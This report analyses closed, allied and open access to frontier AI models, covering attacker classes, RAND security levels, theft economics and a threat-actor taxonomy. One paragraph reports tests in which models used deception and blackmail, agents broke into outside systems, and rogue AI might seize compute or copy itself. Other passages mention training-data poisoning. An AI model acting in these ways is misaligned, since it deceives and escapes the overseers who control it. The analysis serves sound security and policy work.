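# Closed, Allied and Open Access to Frontier AI Research: Who Would Take It and Where Each Model Fails

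## What do closed, allied and open access mean, and what is there to protect?

A frontier AI model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build such models. Training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Whoever pays for the training must decide who else may use the model, who may hold a copy and who may learn how to build another. Governments increasingly want a say in that decision, because a model that helps an engineer find a software flaw can also help an intruder exploit it.

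Under closed access, one developer or one state keeps the weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model) and the key research. Outsiders get at most hosted access, which means using the model on servers its owner controls. Under allied access, the owner shares use of the model, its weights or the research only with chosen states or organisations. Under open access, the owner publishes the weights, the research or both for anyone to copy.

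Allied access takes a diplomatic form and a commercial one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a diplomatic form, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Its computing clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. A paper from the Hoover Institution proposes a looser arrangement, a core "allied ecosystem" for assessing AI threats and preparing defences. The commercial form already exists. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved.

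Few developers fit any of these descriptions completely. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it sells hosted use of GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. It kept the preceding version, GPT-6.1 Astra, inside the company because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It gives GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026. Its researchers have published papers on their methods throughout. Closed, allied and open are therefore ideal types, which describe how a company handles one asset at one time better than they describe the company as a whole.

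*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access more exactly, by which part of the model the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it (query, inspect or modify it), and which group receives it. A company can restrict one of these more than another.

### The ladder of access

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options from fully closed to fully open. The version below adds vetted access, which their list lacks. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, and fine-tuning is further training on examples that the customer supplies.

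| Rung | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Nothing to withdraw |
| Vetted hosted access | Use the model after approval | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Public application | Use the model through one product | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | Yes |
| Public API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
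| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt a version that stays on the owner's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | **No** |
| Weights, data, code and methods | Study and try to repeat the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience), with licence limits | **No** |

Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot take them back. Before release, the model runs on the developer's own machines, and the developer can switch it off. Anthropic had to do so on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.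 Martin (2026) reported the cut-off by the next day in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

No order could have done the same to Llama 4. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone with a stored copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. Licence terms add little control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also treats public weights as the critical boundary on the spectrum of access.

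"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". If a developer publishes only the weights, others can run and change the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. Özcan and colleagues think the term "open source" overstates how much most "open" developers disclose.

The access levels are also less regular than a table suggests. Kembery and colleagues warn that talk of a "spectrum" can suggest that usefulness and risk rise evenly with each step. Vetted access doesn't fit that pattern, because it admits few people but may give them more than the public gets. OpenAI's Daybreak programme controls entry through identity checks, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. Its upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers a specialised model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that,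 in the company's own test, this model completed 95.0% of advanced cybersecurity requests, against 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. The same underlying model can also be offered at two levels. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's roundup, describes Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for verified organisations only.

Access cannot be revoked once someone has a copy. Model weights are the most consequential thing to copy, but a published paper is just as hard to recall, and a customer who loses access to a hosted model still keeps the answers it has already given.

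### Weights, insights, outputs and computing power

Weights are the most valuable single object to protect. RAND, an American policy research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work in its 2024 study of weight security, because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. They are also a discrete file, so their owner can at least say where they are.

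Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, have no such fixed location. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, sort them by the stage at which they help:

- before and during training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data
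- after training, such as the use of human feedback to make a model more helpful
- while the model runs, such as methods that cut its costs or let it reason in steps

Together, they halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. A valuable idea can also be brief enough to leak in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

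Outputs are the text, code and other material that a model returns. Any paying customer gets some, and a rival can use them to train its own model to imitate the first, which is called distillation. Outputs can also be worth stealing for what they contain. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown vulnerabilities. An intruder who copied the exploits before the maintainers fixed the flaws could use them without the model or a data centre.

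Unlike the other assets, computing power can't be copied. A thief can copy a weight file, but chips have to be made in a factory, and they need electricity and a building. This difference affects how much a theft is worth.

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has a working model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the thief can run it, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research. Running the model takes far less hardware than training it did. Generating a few answers takes little, while running thousands of copies in parallel takes a data centre. Altering a model can also take little hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes skilled developers who modify published models with public tools and a single node, roughly one server. Bengio and colleagues think stolen weights would pose much the same dangers as published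 ones, possibly with none of the mitigations that a responsible publisher adds. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

A stolen insight is valuable for the models that the thief can build with it later, since the insight itself cannot be run. Suppose that a laboratory needs 100 days on its cluster to train a model and obtains a method that halves the computing power required. The next model takes 50 days, and the saving recurs with every later model for as long as the method stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which refines a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before publication could have improved every language model it went on to train. For an organisation with chips, data and engineers, such an insight may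 be worth more than any single set of weights. An organisation without those resources cannot use the insight itself, but can sell it to one that has them.

Someone with a model's weights can learn some of the methods used to make them, and Kembery and colleagues observe more generally that a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another. Even so, a developer can sensibly protect different assets to different standards. RAND grades defences from 1 to 5, with each level matched to a class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical laboratory that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted.

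That judgement requires a threat model, a statement of which actors want what, what they can do, and what the owner must protect from them. No one can say whether a laboratory is secure without specifying against whom. RAND asks what it would take to protect a given insight from an adversary of a given capability, and leaves the laboratory to decide which insights are worth the expense.

### What each model of access puts first

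Security specialists distinguish three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can get something, as when only the patient and the doctor can read a medical record. Integrity means that no one has tampered with it, so the dose on a prescription is the dose the doctor wrote. Availability means that it works when someone needs it, as when the pharmacy is open and has the drug.

Under the closed model, confidentiality comes first. Its defenders worry mainly about theft and leaks, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus their study almost entirely on confidentiality. Availability to outsiders comes second and lasts only as long as the owner and its government allow it, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

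The allied model also puts confidentiality towards non-members first, and members receive availability in return for accepting the rules. That offer may not be firm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that the US government may not want to share access or benefits with any other state. The directive of 12 June covered "any foreign national", which includes citizens of allied countries.

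Open access prioritizes availability. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can use it, even if the developer later changes its mind, but the developer gives up confidentiality for everything it publishes.

Integrity does not come first in any of them, which looks like a gap. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that a compromised model used inside a laboratory could corrupt its successors with subtle biases that compound over time. This could happen without any files leaving the laboratory. A company that hosts its model can at least repair it for all users with a single fix, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

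Each arrangement can also have a single point of failure, meaning one person, site, organisation or decision whose failure defeats the whole. Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter in favour of open weights, dated 24 July 2026, which Palantir and Meta joined (Fortune, 2026). The text Microsoft published argues that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models produces "a small number of single points of failure". The signatories have commercial interests (Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run), but their point about closed models is sound. One insider with access to the full weight file can leak a closed developer's model, and one order can cut off its customers' access.

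An allied arrangement can fail if the host cuts off its partners or if the partner with the weakest security fails to protect its share. Publishing a model's weights frees users from dependence on a single supplier, but leaves the decision to publish as the only safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* stresses that one release reaches every class of actor at once, with no way to exclude some of them. A developer that misjudges its model at release cannot correct the mistake by withdrawing it, and people in every country live with the result, even if their own governments would not have allowed the release.

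## Who wants frontier AI, and how does each access model change their motives?

The people who might attack an AI laboratory differ in what they could spend and what they would hope to gain. A government that wants its own frontier industry may seek research it can build on for years. A criminal gang has little use for research but could use a finished model the same day. Terrorists might badly want a model's help, but few are well placed to steal one.

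### Five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) sorts attacks by their resources into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). The resource figures are rough upper limits, and each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
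| OC2 | Professional hacker's opportunistic attack | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-backed group | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
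| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so the same actor can appear in more than one. A capable hacker group's operation is OC2 when it attacks at random and OC3 when it spends months on one target. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities.

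OC3 awkwardly combines ten professional hackers with a single senior researcher who has little money and no hacking skill but can already open the files. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

### What each actor wants

Rival states have the widest aims, since they could run a stolen model, build on stolen research or damage a competitor's work. AI Frontiers notes that China and Russia have both called AI critical to their national competitiveness. It argues that stealing an American model could look better than building one when a training run costs nearly $1 billion and export controls restrict the hardware. A state that wanted to lead rather than follow closely would have to steal a model before its release.

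Public evidence is better on what states can do than on what they have tried against AI laboratories. RAND cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Both figures cover all targets, not just AI laboratories.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become every intelligence agency's top priority, and that agencies would "pay any cost" to get inside the laboratories. He thought research ideas were the more urgent worry, because stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe, while the best algorithmic secrets could be worth a computing cluster ten times larger or more. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the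 most detailed public accusations since then concern copying models' answers, which requires no break-in.

Those accusations are mainly about rival companies. They appear in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies wanted skills such as reasoning and software engineering, and the agencies say copying them saved a good deal of time and money.

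The advisory is stronger evidence about the companies than about the Chinese state. The agencies say only that the government was "likely" aware of the copying, not that it ordered it. China rejects the claims and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain China's AI industry, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The advisory links DeepSeek's copying to R1, a model released in early 2025, but lists GPT-5 among the copied models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, too late to have helped train the original R1.

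American companies may learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware repeats a claim by the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, so anyone can generate such data without evading a ban.

Insiders may act for themselves or for someone else. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential material (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Ding had founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and he had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. The judge set aside the espionage counts because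 the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government in the relevant period (Business Today, 2026). The convictions for trade-secret theft remained. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider will take AI secrets to further his own business, but weaker evidence of direction by a state.

Other insiders don't choose freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the ways to obtain research ideas, as well as getting a candidate hired at the laboratory. Some people expose secrets without any motive. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to AI Frontiers.

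Allied states mostly want dependable use of the best models for their own companies, armed forces and public services. There is little public evidence that they try to steal frontier AI, so concern about them rests on their incentives. They do have the means, since OC4 covers many of the world's foreign intelligence agencies, including some that work for friendly governments.

Criminal groups would want a model that they can run without safeguards or monitoring. They could use it to find software flaws, sell copies of it or demand a ransom from its owner. Here too, the evidence is mostly about capability rather than motive. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. The intrusion shows that someone without state backing can obtain a laboratory's ideas, but not that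 a criminal market for those ideas exists.

Terrorists might want help with planning an attack or making a weapon, but most could not afford to steal a frontier model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper by James Zhang, draws on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 money, close to the OC3 limit. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made the nerve agent sarin, spent about $69 million on its programme, so an expensive operation is possible. In a safety policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects that the people who would gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal a model.

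An AI system acting without authorisation does not fit a scale built from staff, time and money. It most resembles an insider, since it has no budget but a great deal of access. It is unclear whether such a system wants anything in the ordinary sense, so it is safer to ask what it might do during a task. AI Frontiers suggests that it could take over a company's computing resources or copy itself to outside servers. In tests of 16 leading models, Anthropic found that all of them used deception and even blackmail when this helped them reach their goals, and in 2026 AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. An AI system can also expose secrets during ordinary work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could show restricted research to employees without permission to see it.

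### When theft pays

A simple rule helps to compare these motives. Let *p* be the chance that a theft succeeds, *G* the gain if it does and *C* the cost of trying. Theft pays when

*p* × *G* > *C*

or, put another way, when the gain exceeds *C* ÷ *p*. An operation that costs $10 million, the limit for OC4, and has a 10% chance of success needs a gain above $100 million.

Suppose the thief's gain is the training cost it avoids. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A 10% chance of saving $78 million is worth $7.8 million, less than the attempt would cost. The same chance at Gemini Ultra is worth almost $20 million, about twice the cost of the attempt. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it is worth $100 million. Rising training costs alone have therefore turned an expected loss into a large expected profit, at least for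 a thief who would otherwise have paid to train such a model.

The cost may also be lower than it looks. RAND warns against pricing a state's attack as though the state had to develop every tool from scratch, because it can reuse them. If most of the tools already exist and the operation adds only $2 million in costs, the gain needs to exceed only $20 million.

Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateur (OC1) attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. An amateur who spends $1,000 on a 1% chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth $100,000.

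A laboratory can defeat most of the attacks against it and still lose its model, because only one has to succeed. If five independent operations each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%.

The gain is the hardest term to estimate. It is how much better off the thief would be than with the best lawful alternative. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. These figures measure different things, but a rival that believed it could match a model for $5.6 million would have no reason to spend $10 million stealing it, even if the theft were certain to succeed.

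#### What the rule leaves out

Retaliation is the easiest omission to repair, because a thief can add it to the cost. If a state spends $10 million on an operation and expects a 50% chance of being identified and then facing sanctions that would cost it $100 million, its expected cost rises to $60 million. At a 10% chance of success, the gain needed to break even rises from $100 million to $600 million. For an individual, the penalty may be modest compared with the value of the secrets. Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

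Prestige is harder to measure. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Someone who posts a model online gives up the chance to sell it, so the rule can explain that choice only if the gain includes status, principle or amusement.

A saboteur gains from the victim's loss and doesn't need to steal anything. A state too far behind to use a rival's research could therefore still gain by slowing the rival down. According to AI Frontiers, saboteurs would get into a model the same way thieves would, but would aim to change how it behaves. In a 2023 study, researchers manipulated a model's output by inserting as few as 100 poisoned examples into its training data.

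### How each model changes the calculation

Closing access makes theft more expensive and less likely to succeed, but it also makes the model more valuable to steal, because outsiders can't get it any other way. Closure therefore deters a rival only if the gain needed to justify the theft rises above the model's increased value. Suppose stricter security doubles the cost of the earlier operation to $20 million and halves its chance of success to 5%. The necessary gain rises from $100 million to $400 million, which deters a rival that values the model at $300 million. If exclusivity then raises the model's value to that rival to $500 million, the theft is worth attempting again.

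The value of stealing a frontier model may rise quickly. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has every reason to keep that model internal, and that the same ability makes it far more valuable to a thief. A leading state might then put more into stealing it than any criminal group could. RAND's highest security level is designed for that kind of attacker.

For an ally, lawful access lowers the gain from theft because the ally already has most of what it would steal. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to an allied government and hosted access provides $450 million of that. Stealing the weights would add only $50 million, too little to justify the $10 million operation with a 10% chance of success. But if the ally thinks there is an even chance that its host will cut it off, the expected value of hosted access falls to $225 million, the gain from theft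 rises to $275 million, and the theft becomes worth attempting. The American order of June 2026, which suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, gave allies a reason to consider that risk. Access can also deter theft, because an ally caught stealing may lose it.

The benefit does not extend to states outside the arrangement. Sharing gives these states no lawful alternative to theft, and it gives them more targets if members hold copies of the weights.

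No one has a reason to steal what a developer has already published. RAND likewise says that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The NSA, CISA and FBI list of Moonshot AI's alleged sources includes closed models such as Claude and Gemini, as well as the open model gpt-oss-20b. Moonshot needed no disguised accounts to use gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI had already published its weights.

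The developer's next model remains a target, but perhaps a less valuable one, because a thief gains only its advantage over the best published model. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. That lead might be worth billions to a state that sees itself in a race, but very little to a gang that needs a competent programming assistant.

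Publication does not reduce the motive for sabotage and may increase it, because an attacker who secretly altered a model before its release would reach everyone who downloaded it.

| Actor | What it mainly seeks | Closed | Allied | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Unreleased weights, ideas, possibly damage | **Strong motive**, high cost | **Strong motive**, possibly more places to attack | No reason to steal published assets; strong motive for the successor |
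| Allied state | Dependable use | Motive grows if it has no access | Weak motive while access looks secure | Little motive |
| Rival company | Ideas and outputs | Copies paid answers or recruits staff | May also copy from a partner | Uses the published model; still wants unpublished methods |
| Criminal group | Use without safeguards, something to sell | Motive to steal weights or accounts | Motive to take over an approved account | Downloads the model |
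| Terrorist group | Help with planning or weapons | Motive, but seldom the means | Motive, but seldom the means | **Needs no theft** |
| Insider | Money, career, revenge or principle | Secrets command a high price | More people have secrets to sell | Only unpublished work is worth selling |
| Unauthorised AI system | No settled aim; may take resources or copy itself | Acts through its access inside the laboratory | May act through partners' systems as well | Anyone can run it without the developer's oversight |

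Every human actor in the table has the least motive to steal a model under open access. But open access is not necessarily the safest arrangement, because a terrorist group that could never have stolen a model gets one free, and the danger shifts from theft to misuse. RAND's scale measures who could steal a model, so it is of limited use to a developer that plans to release one openly.

### Stating who the attacker is before release

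Zhang's taxonomy addresses the second problem. It describes people who might use an AI system to cause harm and scores them separately on six attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing of the relevant field | Has intuitive mastery of it |
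| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Uses publicly available resources | Runs large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The separate scores preserve differences that a single scale would hide. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with almost no money but has laboratory access and several months. Another is a gang of five with better AI skills and up to $1 million, but little knowledge of its target and only days to act. A single scale might rate both as "moderately capable". The researcher needs help with planning more than with facts, so a developer should test for that danger with trained biologists and long planning tasks. The gang needs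 information about its target, so the developer should test how much the model speeds up that research.

The taxonomy comes from a master's capstone submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, and it needs more testing. Zhang checked it against published criteria for good taxonomies but did not have independent assessors apply it to the same attackers. The examples suggest that assessors might disagree. Zhang puts the graduate researcher's technical skill in the second tier, for people who can run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer products, which fits the first tier. Zhang also acknowledges that the top financial tier is based on few cases.

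It still addresses a real problem. Zhang compared the safety policies of 12 frontier developers and found little consistency in how they describe attackers. Magic, an American AI company, specified someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science, three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other companies wrote only of "well-resourced" actors, and several described no attacker. Two developers can therefore both report that a model gives attackers little help when one means novices and the other means experts.

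A mistaken assumption does more harm when a developer publishes the weights. Suppose a company tests its model only with novices and concludes that it is safe, but a trained biologist then finds it far more useful than the novices did. A company that hosts the model can notice the pattern of requests, tighten its filters and close the account, but it can do none of this if it has published the weights. The assumptions it made before release have to hold for everyone who ever downloads a copy, including people with better methods of altering models than existed at the time.

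Zhang notes that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open weights, have said little in public about the attackers they consider. Zhang proposes that developers record their assumed attackers before testing begins, as researchers do when they register a medical trial, so that they can't choose convenient ones after seeing the results.

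## Can a closed developer keep its weights and ideas from a state?

The hardest attacker for a closed developer to plan for is a leading state that makes stealing the developer's model a top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach the level of security needed to stop such an operation. Developers have a better chance of stopping criminals and a state's more routine operations, and a better chance of protecting weights than research ideas.

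### How RAND graded attacks and defences

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, come from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers first asked how anyone might get at a weight file. They interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff from frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats, and searched for evidence of real attacks. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning routes that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

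- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing genuine passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance to a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model through its answers
- reaching data or networks that seem isolated, for instance by wiretap
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
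- compromising a supplier
- human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or getting a spy hired

Only the first four are digital security in the usual sense. A developer with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee, and RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protections. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if obtaining them would take further steps. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so the scores are rough summaries of opinion. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone from amateurs to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for states. A company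 that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

RAND used the scores to build the levels. If a vector scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND generally put the defence against that vector in the level for that class. Each level also includes the defences from all lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to research ideas in 2026, and the last column below gives examples of their additions.

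| Level | What it should stop | Examples for weights | Examples for research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls, basic staff training | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Sharing only with teams that need the research, exit procedures for leavers |
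| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, two independent layers of security | Formal compartments, screening of new staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | A completely isolated network, eight layers | Cleared staff, no remote work, no one working across the top compartments |

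No level promises complete protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks it is designed for, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. RAND thought that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that developers would probably need the national security community's help to reach SL5.

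The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least certain for state attackers, who matter most here. It also mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND adds that a company's task is much harder if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against domestic targets.

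### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

The large size of a weight file makes it harder to steal. RAND estimates that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 10 kilobytes leave each second, copying the whole file would take more than six years. At that rate, a 1,000-word note explaining how the developer trained the model, which is about 6 kilobytes, could leave in under a second.

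A cap that tight would also limit legitimate use. If each token takes about four bytes, 10 kilobytes a second is 2,500 tokens, enough to serve 50 people at 50 tokens a second each. A developer that uses its model only for internal research might accept that, but one with millions of customers could not. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to normal use.

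Ideas are hard to guard for reasons besides their size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider how many people need to know an idea, where it exists and whether outsiders can infer it. Many engineers may have to know a training technique to apply it. Outsiders can work out some ideas from the product, as they did with models that reason in steps. More valuable ideas are not reliably easier to protect, so a developer may not be able to guard only a few obvious secrets.

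The evidence for these judgements comes mainly from a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts took part in person and ten separately. They answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Judgements from 20 people cannot establish how often such attacks succeed, but they show which attacks specialists consider feasible.

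The researchers identified 44 attack vectors and kept the nine categories from the earlier study. Six of the vectors are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- people who draw information out of employees in conversation
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- people who read a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that leads a model to gather and pass on secrets

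The first five work because a person can explain, display or remember an idea. They would do little to help someone steal a file of several terabytes.

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They worried about both spies and employees who reveal secrets by accident in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Technical controls alone cannot prevent these leaks, because the employee is allowed to know the secret and needs no computer to pass it on.

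The central defence for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. If each of 200 researchers knows a complete training method and has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. If only ten people know the whole method, the chance falls to about 1%. The other 190 may still know parts of it, so an attacker could try to assemble the method from several sources.

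The rules become stricter at each level. Teams at the second level avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. The third level adds formal compartments, with lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. The fourth adds encryption between compartments, so that a planted employee should reach only one area of research. The fifth bars everyone from working across the most sensitive compartments, which is especially difficult in AI research because scientists often need to combine ideas from several areas.

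### How far developers have got

Developers have publicly recognised the problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and lists the security of model weights among the common elements. The comparison uses policies that predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's. These policies are promises, so they are weak evidence of how well a company would withstand an attack. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies linked a model's abilities to the security it required but did not yet contain concrete plans for providing it.

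Outside estimates place the industry somewhere between basic good practice and SL5. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures for the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page about a project that began in March 2025, puts current best practice below SL5 and says the industry is unlikely, on its present path, to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The institute has an interest in stressing this gap because the page promotes an effort to close it, but its view agrees with what RAND found in 2024. None of these estimates assigns a level to a named company.

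Actual incidents are better evidence than promises, although the public record is thin. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or two leaks, but the two findings are compatible if a leak by someone with permission to hold the file does not count as theft.

The security lapses reported in 2026 exposed other assets. An unauthorised group was able to use Anthropic's Mythos when only selected companies were supposed to be testing it, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting. The group got in using information from a breach at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data, and access that one member had through contract work, but it did not obtain a copy of the model.

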